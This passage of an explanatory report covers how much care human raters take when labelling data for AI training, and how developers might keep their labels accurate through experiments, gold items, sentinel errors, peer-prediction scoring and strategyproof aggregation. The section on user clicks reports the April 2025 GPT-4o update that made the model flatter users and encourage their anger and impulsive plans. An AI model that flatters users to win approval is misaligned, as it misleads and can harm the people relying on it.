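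In an earlier case, the vendor Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's models. The programme was supposed to employ specialists. Futurism, relaying an investigation by the magazine Inc., reports that, according to internal documents, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Many of the people who submitted the spam still got paid.

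Scale AI disputed the story. A spokesperson said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). Both accounts could be partly true, since a vendor can pay for bad work and then throw it away. A developer who buys labels needs to know how much bad work remains after the vendor's checks, and neither account includes that figure.

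Gibberish is also easier to find than an invented preference. Someone on a project like this who is willing to submit nonsense that a reviewer can read may be even less careful when the job needs only a click.

### What users reward when they click

Of all the feedback used in AI training, a thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user is the most like a vote in a mass election. Users know best what they wanted from their question, but they are free to reward an answer for making them feel good.

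The usual checks for careless labels don't work well when the labels come from a product's users. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that a company can't plant gold items among questions that users write themselves, or require users to rate an answer twice. For the screens where ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, they propose generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while a careless user should choose each about half the time.

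Their model gives the chance that a user picks the stronger model's response as

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a careless one 50%, and one with an η of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The standard error is about 7 percentage points after 50 choices, which is small enough to distinguish attentive users from careless ones most of the time. After five choices it is about 20 points, and the data reveal almost nothing about a user's attentiveness. The method would therefore suit a company with many repeat raters better than one whose users click occasionally.

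The company also has to know μ from another source. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing, if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ.

A test of the method used 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Training only on choices from the 80% who seemed most attentive produced better models. In one comparison, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 60% to 64%. As expected, filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model. But each simulated user either paid attention or chose at random. A real user who read every word but always rewarded flattery would look attentive if the stronger model flattered more, and careless if it flattered less.

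OpenAI had to deal with that kind of preference in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans, and the company began withdrawing the update after three days. OpenAI said publicly that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes. The company thought these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it acknowledged that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

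The episode is good evidence that users' clicks can train a model to follow a preference many of them share, but it doesn't establish that the clicks were careless or that users favored praise because each click had little influence. Many people may just like praise, and would have rewarded it even if their click had been the only one. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

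### Telling expression from belief

Survey researchers have a similar problem when supporters of rival parties answer factual questions differently. The two sides may believe different things, or they may know the same facts and answer to show support for their party. In a 2015 study, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered some Americans small payments for correct answers, which cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. Also paying people to admit that they didn't know cut the gap to about a fifth of its original size, so much of it did not reflect sincere belief.

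Payment might have worked by making people think harder, so these results alone don't distinguish expression from carelessness. In 2017 Schaffner and Luks asked a question so easy that thinking harder should not have mattered. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's, without naming either event, and asked which contained more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. Some of those Trump voters had probably recognised the pictures from the news and answered to support their side.

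Developers could look for the same pattern in labels. If raters choose an indignant but wrong answer less often when they are paid for accuracy, but don't spend longer reading, they probably already knew it was wrong. If they also spend longer reading, carelessness is a better explanation. Raters whose choices don't change may sincerely think the indignant answer is better, or may care more about expressing their view than about the payment.

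### Which signs change with a rater's share

None of these studies told people how much their answers would count and then measured their care. The two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used allow a rough comparison, because each PluriHarms rater supplied about 1% of the ratings, while PRISM had around 1,400 raters with enough data to compare, so the average one supplied less than 0.1%. The typical rater was inconsistent on 37% of pairs in PluriHarms and 56% in PRISM, as we would expect if people take less care when their labels are a smaller share of the total. But this is weak evidence, because PRISM raters were judging whole responses, which have more qualities to weigh up, and some of the pairs counted as inconsistent were probably different responses to similar prompts.

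Suspected AI use can differ widely between groups of raters even when each rater's share of the answers is the same. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, it was ten times as common among participants from Mechanical Turk as among those from Prolific, although each participant supplied about one fiftieth of their group's answers. If a developer had expanded a small Prolific project by hiring thousands of people from Mechanical Turk, the quality of the work might have fallen sharply for reasons unrelated to how little each label counted.

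## How to test whether dilution is the cause

A developer can separate the effect of dilution from the effects of changes in hiring, pay and difficulty by recruiting raters from one pool, giving them identical work, and telling them different but true things about how much their labels count. The closest study, by Klockmann and colleagues, used choices with no right answers, so its results can't be used to tell whether anyone judged less accurately.

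### Five groups of raters

In the proposed experiment, each rater makes 80 judgements in about two hours for a flat $30. After a practice round, the researchers assign each rater at random to one of five groups.

| Group | What raters learn about their labels | True share of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole trainer | Nobody else's labels will train this model | 100% |
| One of two | One other person's labels will train it too | 50% |
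| One of 100 | 99 other people's labels will train it too | 1% |
| One of 10,000 | 9,999 other people's labels will train it too | 0.01% |
| Told nothing | They will train a model | 0.01% |

With 350 raters in each group, keeping these promises requires 530 small reward models: 350 for the sole trainers, 175 for the pairs, four for the groups of 100 and one for the group of 10,000, which would include the raters who were told nothing. Where the experiment has too few raters for a model, the team can add labels from earlier raters. Klockmann and colleagues gave each decider a real 1% share this way, by pooling the decider's 30 choices with those of 99 earlier participants. The largest model would need about 744,000 labels from 9,300 earlier raters, so probably only a developer with an archive of past projects could build it. A university team could limit its largest group to 1,000, which would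 need only 300 earlier raters.

Each model also needs to be used for something, such as choosing the answers that ten volunteers get to their own questions, because a rater who is the only trainer of a model that nobody uses has little influence. Every model should have the same number of volunteers, since raters might work harder for a larger audience.

Each rater should hear only one of the statements, because the lasting habits that Treiman and colleagues found could carry over from one group to another. The researchers would wait until after the last label to ask every rater how much influence they thought they had, because asking earlier would make even the group that was told nothing think about it.

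### Surveys whose answers have consequences

Economists who use surveys to value things like clean rivers have a similar problem, because respondents who say they would pay $50 usually know that nobody will collect it. These economists call a survey consequential if respondents care about a decision and think their answers might affect it.

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, argue that the chance that an answer counts shouldn't affect which answer people give, as long as it is above zero. Suppose a group votes on whether everyone must buy something. If the vote is less likely to count, a voter gains less from a right answer and loses less from a wrong one, but the right answer stays the same. If the vote can't count, all answers are equally good for the voter.

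An experiment at a sports card show in Tucson tested this. Groups voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 for a ticket stub from a famous baseball game. If a majority voted yes, a ten-sided die decided whether the vote would count.

| Chance that a yes majority would count | Voted yes | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 46% | 96 |
| 80% | 41% | 46 |
| 50% | 48% | 52 |
| 20% | 44% | 50 |
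| 0% | 60% | 58 |

This looks like a step at zero, as the theory predicts. Chance would produce a gap that large between the last row and the others only about 4% of the time. The evidence that nothing changes above zero is weaker, because with so few voters the true difference between a 20% chance and certainty could be 15 points in either direction. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2013), a later paper on the same kind of test, also reports results consistent with the theory.

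The 2004 paper also considers whether people think less carefully when their vote is less likely to count, which would make their answers more erratic. It found no sign of this for chances between 20% and 100%. But deciding whether a ticket stub is worth $10 takes much less effort than checking a legal claim. The lowest chance above zero was also far higher than the 1% or 0.01% share that many raters would have in the proposed experiment. Raters might treat 0.01% as zero and behave like the voters in the last row.

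In two further versions, everyone got the stub free if the vote passed but the die roll meant it didn't count. Support rose to 58% when the chance of having to pay was 80%, and to 71% when it was 20%. People were voting with the chance of a free stub in mind. Raters might similarly label with future work in mind if they thought their labels affected whether the project would continue, so the researchers should tell every group the same thing about future work.

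Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, found that people gave more to charity as their choice became less likely to count, and that the increase was gradual rather than sudden. They asked people how much of a sum of money to give and varied the chance that the choice would take effect. Online, people gave 18% when their choice was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance, and donations rose with each reduction in between. In a laboratory version with 71 people, the researchers shredded some of the sealed choices unread. People gave 25% when their choice had a 15 in 16 chance of counting and 38% when it had a 3 in 16 chance, though this result was only marginally significant.

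Someone who cares only about consequences should give the same amount whatever the chance that their choice takes effect, for the same reason as the ticket stub voters. So should someone who cares only about duty. But someone who weighs consequences against duty will give more as the chance falls, as in the low-cost theory of expressive voting.

Chen and Schonger also used decision times to check whether people thought less when their choice was unlikely to count. In the laboratory, people took about as long whether or not their choice was likely to count. Online, where the researchers had times only for the whole session, people were quickest when their choice was certain to count, the opposite of what we would expect if they were being lazy about choices that probably wouldn't count. Not every experiment that varies the chance of a choice counting finds an effect. Tyran and Wagner describe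 a 1992 experiment by Carter and Guerette in which people could donate part of $2, with a high or low chance that the decision would be binding. The results did not clearly support the low-cost theory.

The results may differ because giving to charity, unlike buying a ticket stub, has a moral side. If so, dilution should change raters' choices more on emotionally or politically charged items than on neutral ones.

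People's beliefs about their influence may matter as well as what researchers tell them. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, had 220 people in Quebec vote on 12 tree-planting projects that would cost them between C$10 and C$75. Three groups knew they might really have to pay. The fourth knew only that a government agency would see the results, and its answers implied a different willingness to pay. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only people who saw more than a weak chance of influencing policy. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, and people who trust the government to listen may also value trees differently. The labelling experiment should therefore compare raters by the group they were assigned to, not by how much influence they believe they have.

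Having more influence can make people less candid. Sun and Vásquez argue that respondents who think a survey counts, but doubt that the government will deliver the policy, deliberately understate what they would pay for it. Jawahar and Williams, in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies of performance reviews and found that scores were a third of a standard deviation higher when employers used them for decisions such as pay or promotion than when the purpose was research or feedback. Sole trainers might likewise read more closely but still distort their answers. Researchers therefore need items with known answers, because they can't assume the sole trainers' choices are correct.

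### Measuring effort, consistency and honesty

The 80 judgements would include 20 gold items, ten pairs shown twice with the positions swapped, and 40 sets of three responses.

Gold accuracy and reading time measure effort, and the repeated pairs measure consistency. Some gold items should take twenty seconds to check and others several minutes. If dilution makes raters save effort, accuracy should fall most on the slow items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) found that online workers who drew boxes around objects in images became less accurate as an image required more boxes.

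To help ensure that raters do their own work, the researchers could ban chatbots in every group, ask for a written reason on a few items, and record pasted text and switches to other windows. Drawing too much attention to these measures would change the result. In an experiment on following AI advice in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the control group switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time. People who were told that a researcher would review their AI use switched 6.9 percentage points less often and got fewer answers right. The consent form has to mention the recording, but it can do so briefly and in the same words for everyone.

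The sets of three responses separate raters' mistakes from choices they make to express themselves. One response in each set would be worse than the other two in every respect, like Shayo and Harel's third option. For the tenancy question, the set could include the accurate response, the indignant one, and one that is inaccurate, confusing and rude. Half of the sets would be on charged topics and half on neutral ones, such as how to descale a kettle, and the errors would be equally hard to spot in both halves.

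Suppose sole trainers choose the worst response 2% of the time and the indignant one 20% of the time, while raters who are one of 10,000 choose them 5% and 30% of the time. If raters choose the worst response only when clicking at random, and random clicks split evenly among the three responses, then random clicks make up 6% of the sole trainers' answers and 15% of the other raters'. That difference would raise the indignant response's share from 20% to only about 21%, so something else must explain the other nine points. If appealing but wrong answers gained as much on the kettle questions, raters were probably using a shortcut, such as judging by length. If they gained only on charged questions, feelings are the likelier cause, and reading times would help show whether raters knew about the error or reacted to the tone at a glance.

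### How many raters it would take

Suppose dilution lowers gold accuracy from 85% to 82%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.03² ≈ 2,400 judgements

if the judgements are independent. They aren't, because a rater who gets one item wrong is more likely to get others wrong. With 20 gold items per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. That makes about 7,000 judgements, or 350 raters per group. Five groups would take 1,750 raters and about $52,500 in wages.

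A pilot should measure the correlation first, because if it is 0.2, each group would need about 580 raters. Adding gold items helps less than adding people. Doubling them to 40 per rater would reduce the number of raters needed only from 350 to about 295.

With the same 350 raters, the researchers could detect a drop in repeat consistency from 85% to about 81.5%. But if 1% of raters normally used a chatbot, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,300 raters per group. With several outcomes and groups to compare, at least one difference will probably look significant by chance, so the researchers should register one main comparison in advance.

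### How the experiment could mislead

Raters might not believe what they are told. Someone told they are the sole trainer may assume that a company would never build a model from one stranger's clicks. If the groups then work equally well, the final question about influence will show whether dilution had no effect or raters didn't believe the message. Even a message that people believe may not motivate them. Kornhauser, Minahan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy for Increasing Student Motivation on Low-Stakes Assessments*, appealed to students' sense of academic citizenship before a test that didn't count towards their grades, and neither motivation nor scores seemed to improve.

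Telling raters their share also draws attention to something that most of them seldom consider. Comparing the group told it is one of 10,000 with the group told nothing isolates this effect, because both have the same real influence. If the informed raters are less careful, hearing the number made them so, and the same dilution may do less harm on an ordinary project where nobody mentions it.

People who volunteer for a two-hour study may be more curious or conscientious than contractors, and they have less time to get bored. The best test would use a vendor's existing raters for several weeks, with their consent. Raters who talk to each other could then discover that they were told different things, so the researchers might have to assign whole teams to each group rather than individuals, which would require many more people.

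Strong checks could hide the effect by making sole trainers and diluted raters all work carefully. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried several standard ways of improving quality, and the only one that worked was visible gold, which regularly tells workers how accurate they are. The main experiment should therefore use hidden gold items and flat pay. A second version with a project's normal checks would show whether any effect remains.

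The test can also mislead if bored raters quit one group more often than another, as may have happened in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, because the group that loses more of them will look too careful. Telling raters which group they are in only after they have started, and paying the $30 only for finished work, should keep most of them from leaving.

### Which results would favour each theory

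The table shows what gold accuracy might look like if dilution lowers it by three points in total. The third row assumes raters respond to how many times smaller their share becomes.

| Explanation | Sole trainer | One of two | One of 100 | One of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational ignorance, with care proportional to influence | 85% | 83.5% | 82% | 82% |
| Diffusion of responsibility, in a single step | 85% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
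| Equal fall for each tenfold cut in share | 85% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 82% |
| Fixed warm glow and checks only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The first two rows differ only in the one-of-two group, by 1.5 points. Detecting that difference by comparing the group with the one-of-100 group would take about 1,440 raters in each. A cheaper test would add 350 raters who each share a model with one other person but whose labels carry 99% of the weight. These raters should be about as accurate as sole trainers if influence matters, and about three points less accurate if sharing itself matters, although some might feel that a colleague with 1% of the weight hardly counts.

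Gold accuracy is a poor test of the low-cost and moral-bias theories because they are about which answers people choose to give. The charged sets of three would test the low-cost theory. Testing the moral-bias theory would require a few extra questions that set ethics against self-interest, such as whether AI companies should pay raters more. To test concern for users, the researchers could truthfully tell another group that its model will answer 1,000 people instead of ten.

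The last two columns matter most to a developer who already employs a hundred raters. If accuracy is the same in both groups of 350 raters, the result rules out a drop of more than about two points from further dilution under those conditions.

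## How to keep raters careful when each label counts for little

A developer has to decide what the labels are for before deciding which answers to discourage. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or a representative group of raters can exercise authority, so that the developer follows its decisions even when disagreeing with them.

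The examples and checks in this table come from the paper. The last column applies its distinction to expressive labelling.

| Role | Example | Suitable checks | An expressive answer is a fault if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the developer's judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Gold items, agreement between raters | The developer would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Agreement between raters | The rater believes another answer is true |
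| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | Neither | It misstates the views the rater was asked about |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election, or refuse? | Neither | The rater would not want the model to follow it |

The law on repainting costs is a matter of fact, so a rater who knowingly picks the wrong answer to side with the tenant is at fault. If the question were instead whether chatbots should sympathise with tenants at all, a rater with the authority to decide would be doing the job if they picked the sympathetic response because they want chatbots to behave that way, but not if they picked it for pleasure and counted on everyone else to outvote them. Careless labelling is a fault in every role, because a rater who hasn't read the responses has nothing to contribute.

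In 2022, OpenAI's researchers treated raters as an extension of their own judgment. They wrote that they were aligning their model "to our preferences", and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off for applicants. But they also told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves a rater unsure whose standard to apply. Where raters are meant to use their own judgment, a cut-off like OpenAI's would exclude people who disagree with the researchers. Dropping inconsistent raters could also exclude differing views, since Ghafouri and colleagues found these raters more lenient about harm in one dataset.

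*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting the work into separate questions, each with its own role. For the tenancy answer, the developer could ask about legal accuracy and tone separately. A rater who sympathises with the tenant could then give response A credit for warmth without calling it accurate. This might reduce expressive labelling with little extra work, but nobody seems to have tested it.

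### Paying for accuracy

If an item has a right answer, the developer can pay raters for finding it. Suppose the developer pays a bonus for each gold item a rater gets right, and the rater can't tell gold items from ordinary ones. Care costs the rater time and effort on every item, but it earns a bonus only when the item is gold and care makes the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. Care is therefore worth the rater's while if

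bonus per pass ≥ cost of care / (checking rate × gain in accuracy)

Suppose care takes 10 cents' worth of a rater's effort per item and raises accuracy from 50% to 85%. If 5% of items are gold (items with known answers), the bonus for each correct gold label must be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.35) = $5.71 to make care worthwhile. If 20% are gold, $1.43 is enough.

A careful rater earns an average bonus of 24 cents per item, or about $121 over 500 items, whether the developer checks 5% of the items or 20%. Checking more often therefore doesn't save money on bonuses, but it does make pay depend less on luck, since the total would typically vary by about $10 at 5% and $5 at 20%. However, at the higher rate, a fifth of the labels would go to items whose answers the developer already knows.

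The formula doesn't include the rater's share of the dataset, so a bonus large enough to make care worthwhile in a team of ten is also large enough in a workforce of ten thousand. Dilution matters only if raters were already taking care partly because they wanted to improve the model. If a rater valued that improvement at 2 cents an item and 5% of items were checked, a bonus of $4.57 per passed check would be enough. If the rater lost that motive entirely, the necessary bonus would rise to $5.71.

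Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items need clear answers and should look like the rest of the work. They suggest using an existing reward model to find pairs where one response is clearly better, then having experts check them. In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, they compared such items with obvious tests such as "Please select the first option". Raters who passed all the realistic items were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who failed at least one, and this gap was wider than the one for the obvious tests. This is evidence that realistic gold items identify good raters, though it doesn't establish that a bonus would turn bad raters into good ones.

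Using a reward model to choose gold items could also produce poor ones. If the model learned to favour length, many of its highest-confidence pairs will have the longer response marked as correct, and the developer will be paying raters to choose longer responses.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a contract that pays a base wage and a bonus for passing a test on n gold items. As n grows, the test becomes more reliable, so raters can safely reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. The developer's loss from being unable to observe effort therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 gold items to 100 would cut it by a little more than half.

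None of this helps with unpaid users who click a thumbs-up. The developer has to give less weight to the inattentive ones instead, as Cai and Li propose.

### When an AI tool already gets most answers right

Some raters see an AI tool's suggested answer before they give their own. If the tool is right 80% of the time and a careful rater is right 85% of the time, care adds only 5 percentage points of accuracy. If 5% of items are checked, the bonus must rise to 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.05) = $40 per passed check. The bonus then averages $1.70 per item, and most of it pays for right answers the rater could have copied from the tool.

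The more accurate the tool, the larger the bonus has to be. In the example, the tool is wrong on 20% of items and a careful rater catches a quarter of its mistakes. If it were wrong on only 2%, and the rater still caught a quarter of its mistakes, the bonus would have to be $400.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem extends well beyond simple bonuses. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the tool's error rate. More elaborate rules might slow the growth to log(1/p), so that a fall in the error rate from 20% to 2% would multiply the minimum pay by about 2.4. But no rule based only on accuracy can stop the growth, and neither can rewarding agreement between raters.

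When raters check a tool's answers, one solution is to make the tool give a wrong answer on a small share of items, called sentinels, and pay a bonus only for correcting those. A rater who copies the tool never earns the bonus. If 5% of items are sentinels and a careful rater catches a quarter of the errors, the bonus must be $0.10 / (0.05 × 0.25) = $8 to pay that rater an average of $0.10 per item, however accurate the tool usually is.

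| Arrangement | Right without care | Right with care | Smallest bonus per pass | Average bonus per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool, 5% gold items | 50% | 85% | $5.71 | $0.24 |
| No tool, 20% gold items | 50% | 85% | $1.43 | $0.24 |
| Tool, 5% gold items | 80% | 85% | $40 | $1.70 |
| Tool, 5% sentinels | 0% | 25% | $8 | $0.10 |

Invented errors may not resemble the tool's real ones, so Yin and colleagues also suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. They tested the method only by simulating workers on existing survey and protein data. The method requires the developer to control the tool. A rater who secretly pastes the item into a different chatbot won't see the planted error, and may get the bonus without reading anything. To catch that rater, the developer would need items that popular chatbots get wrong.

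### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

Close calls may have no known correct answer against which to reward raters. Paying raters for agreeing with one another instead can penalize the most careful. A rater who spots the legal error in the tenancy answer may guess that only 40% of other raters will spot it too. By that estimate, the rater has a 40% chance of earning the agreement bonus by reporting the error and a 60% chance by hiding it.

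Peer prediction is meant to remove this temptation. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes the original method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. The developer uses one rater's label to forecast another rater's, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

Suppose the developer knows from similar items that when one rater picks the accurate response, another picks it 40% of the time, and that when one rater picks the indignant response, another picks the accurate one only 10% of the time. The penalty is the square of the forecast's error. A rater who has spotted the mistake can expect a lower penalty for reporting it than for hiding it, even though most raters will disagree. Reporting it produces the correct forecast of 40% and an average penalty of 0.24, while hiding it would produce a forecast of 10% and an average penalty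 of 0.33.

But raters who stop reading can get an even lower penalty. If they all pick the indignant response every time, the forecast is 10%, nobody picks the accurate response, and the penalty is 0.01, compared with an average of about 0.11 for honest raters. The developer also has to know the 40% and 10% figures in advance.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that avoids the need for those figures by asking raters to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. If 30% of raters choose the accurate response but the typical prediction was 20%, that choice scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The indignant response scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, despite being more popular. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they should expect others to underestimate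 how common it is. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

A group of raters could try to cheat by agreeing to choose the same answer while predicting that few raters will choose it. They would lose points for their bad predictions, but might still gain more than they lost.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying raters for agreement and work out when it encourages honesty. Raters rank several items and earn more for each pair they put in the same order as another rater. They can expect to earn the most by ranking honestly if, whatever they have noticed, their honest ordering of any pair is more likely than not to match another rater's. Chen and colleagues prove that this condition holds in several standard models of ranking. The proof assumes that raters have no reason before reading to expect one item to do better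 than another, and that their errors don't favour particular items, as they would if raters shared a taste for length. Raters could also coordinate by always putting the left-hand response first, though showing each rater a different order would stop that. The tests used simulated rankings and a dataset of people's tastes in sushi, so they don't show how paid raters would behave.

The best evidence from real workers comes from *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), which compared social and financial incentives in an experiment in an online labour market. Workers analysed the content of a website, and they were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and money depended on it. Most of the other incentives had weak effects.

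*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, found no such benefit. They asked British participants on Prolific how far they agreed with seven statements, on topics such as torture and free will, and aimed for 175 people in each of four groups. People who could earn truth serum bonuses answered much like people on a flat fee, although an earlier study with the same questions had found a difference. The design could have missed a small effect. The study also found weak evidence that predicting others' answers by itself changed people's own answers.

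The results may differ because the tasks did. Stating an opinion takes little effort, and people with no reason to lie will mostly tell the truth without an incentive. Analysing a website takes work, so an incentive can make more difference. Comparing two chatbot answers is closer to the website task. But raters can try harder without understanding the scoring formula, so a promise to check their answers might have worked just as well.

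### How rewards for being right can backfire

Paying each rater for being right can make the group less accurate. In *When Voters Like to be Right*, Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek (2021) study committees whose members want the group to choose correctly but also gain if their own vote is right.

In the authors' example, one option has an 80% chance of being correct, and each member receives a private clue that is right 75% of the time. To put this in terms of labelling, suppose everyone knows that the longer response is better on 80% of items, and that reading both responses points to the better one 75% of the time. A rater whose reading favours the shorter response should still believe that the longer one is better with probability

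(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 4/7, or 57%

A rater who wants to be right will therefore choose the longer response, even when they read both and think the shorter one is better. If nine raters all do this, their majority is right 80% of the time. If all nine instead reported what they found from reading, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 95% of the time.

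Committee members who care about the group's decision have a reason to share their clues, but that reason weakens as each vote becomes less likely to decide the result. The personal reward for being right stays the same, so in a large enough committee even a tiny reward outweighs concern for the decision, and the group does no better than if nobody had received a clue. Midjord and colleagues find that this can happen with fewer than 30 members.

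One suggestion is that committees may do better if nobody holds members individually responsible for being right. This is hard to apply to raters, because committee members are given their information, while raters have to read to get theirs. Raters may not bother to read without an individual reward.

It would be safer to choose gold items so that the longer response is better on exactly half of them. A rater who follows what they read then passes 75% of the time, while one who relies on length passes 50%. If the longer response is better on 80% of the items, a rater can pass 80% without reading. Reading never improves on that, so no bonus is large enough to make reading worthwhile.

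### Raters who try to steer the model

Some raters may read carefully but misreport their preferences to move the model towards their own tastes. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that some existing methods for combining different people's preferences let a rater gain by lying. In one of their examples, two raters each care about only one quality, say brevity for the first and caveats for the second. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caveats. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike caveats as much as the second likes them, caveats cancel out and B wins. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's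 falls from 0.5 to 0.

Removing every incentive for raters to misreport their preferences can make the resulting model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters and no further assumptions, any method that does this (a "strategyproof" method) will in some cases deliver at most 1/k of the benefit of the best model, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either let one rater decide or choose between two fixed options. This is a worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

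Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, then takes the median weight for each feature of a response. Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. If five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last rater claims 50 instead of 5, the average jumps from 3 to 12 while the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty by preparing for the worst plausible medians. Raters still have some incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each of them supplies more labels.

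The guarantee on model quality weakens as the number of raters grows, unless each rater supplies more labels. Part of the possible loss is proportional to k/√n, where each of k raters supplies n labels, so keeping that part constant with ten times as many raters would take 100 times as many labels from each. The guarantee also assumes that a weighted sum of known features describes what each rater wants, and that the developer can adjust those features independently.

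Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find two fully strategyproof methods in a setting where each person's benefit adds up over separate questions. The developer can hold a vote on each question, counting which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. This stops exaggeration, but 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 who care a great deal. Alternatively, the developer can pick one rater at random and follow that person's preferences. A rater's report then matters only if they are picked, and in that case an honest report gets them the model they want.

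Neither method gives raters a reason to read. With 10,000 raters, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning the draw, and economists have used this kind of lottery to make votes count for less. The methods also wouldn't deter someone who misreports to please a reviewer. Most large projects probably don't need them, because in ordinary pooled training a lone rater with 0.05% of the labels has little influence on the model. They would be more useful where a few specialists supply most of the labels on a topic.

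### Making each label count for more

Developers can also try to make each label count for more, or at least make raters feel that it does. The easiest way is to tell raters what their labels are for. In the medical image experiment, this made people do more work but hardly improved its accuracy. Going into much more detail may be unwise, because raters could take less pride in the work if they learned how little each label counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters can gain by misreporting once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Developers can explain what the labels are for without explaining how they combine them.

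Showing raters what their work changed is harder, because one label changes so little that an honest report on it would be discouraging. The effect of a month's labels on one topic would be more impressive. To show it, the developer could retrain a small reward model without those labels and show the rater which answers the two versions rank differently. The closest test of showing raters their effect is the MovieLens experiment, which measured how many films volunteers rated, not how carefully.

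Putting one named rater in charge of a topic makes that person's labels actually count for more, since a rater with 0.05% of a project's labels can supply all of those on tenancy law. The Frankfurt experiment suggests that the rater may need sole responsibility, because people were more selfish when they shared the training with even one other person. Nobody seems to have tried this with preference raters.

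Relying on one rater for a topic may teach the model that person's habits. Gold items are a better safeguard than a second rater, whose presence might make the first feel again that somebody else will catch the mistakes. The arrangement suits questions of fact and house style, but it works poorly where raters are supposed to have authority, because a lone rater doesn't represent anyone.

Using fewer raters for longer is a less promising way to make them more careful. If a project needs 100,000 labels, 200 raters would each supply 0.5% of them, and 20 raters would each supply 5%. The experiments on paid work and on training algorithms give little reason to expect more care at 5% than at 0.5%. But raters are easier to check when each one supplies more labels. With 5,000 labels per person instead of 500, the standard error on how often someone chooses the response on the left falls from 2.2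 percentage points to 0.7.

Using fewer raters also makes the data depend more on who is hired. If 20% of available raters always click the longer response, they will usually make up 15% to 25% of a group of 200, but could easily make up anywhere from 5% to 35% of a group of 20. Raters who stay for months may also grow tired or drift in their judgements.

### Which measures to try first

This ranking puts the most weight on evidence that people did better work, and uses cost to separate measures with similar evidence.

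| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Regular feedback on gold items | Improved online workers' accuracy at marking images | Labels that add no new data, and a steady supply of fresh items |
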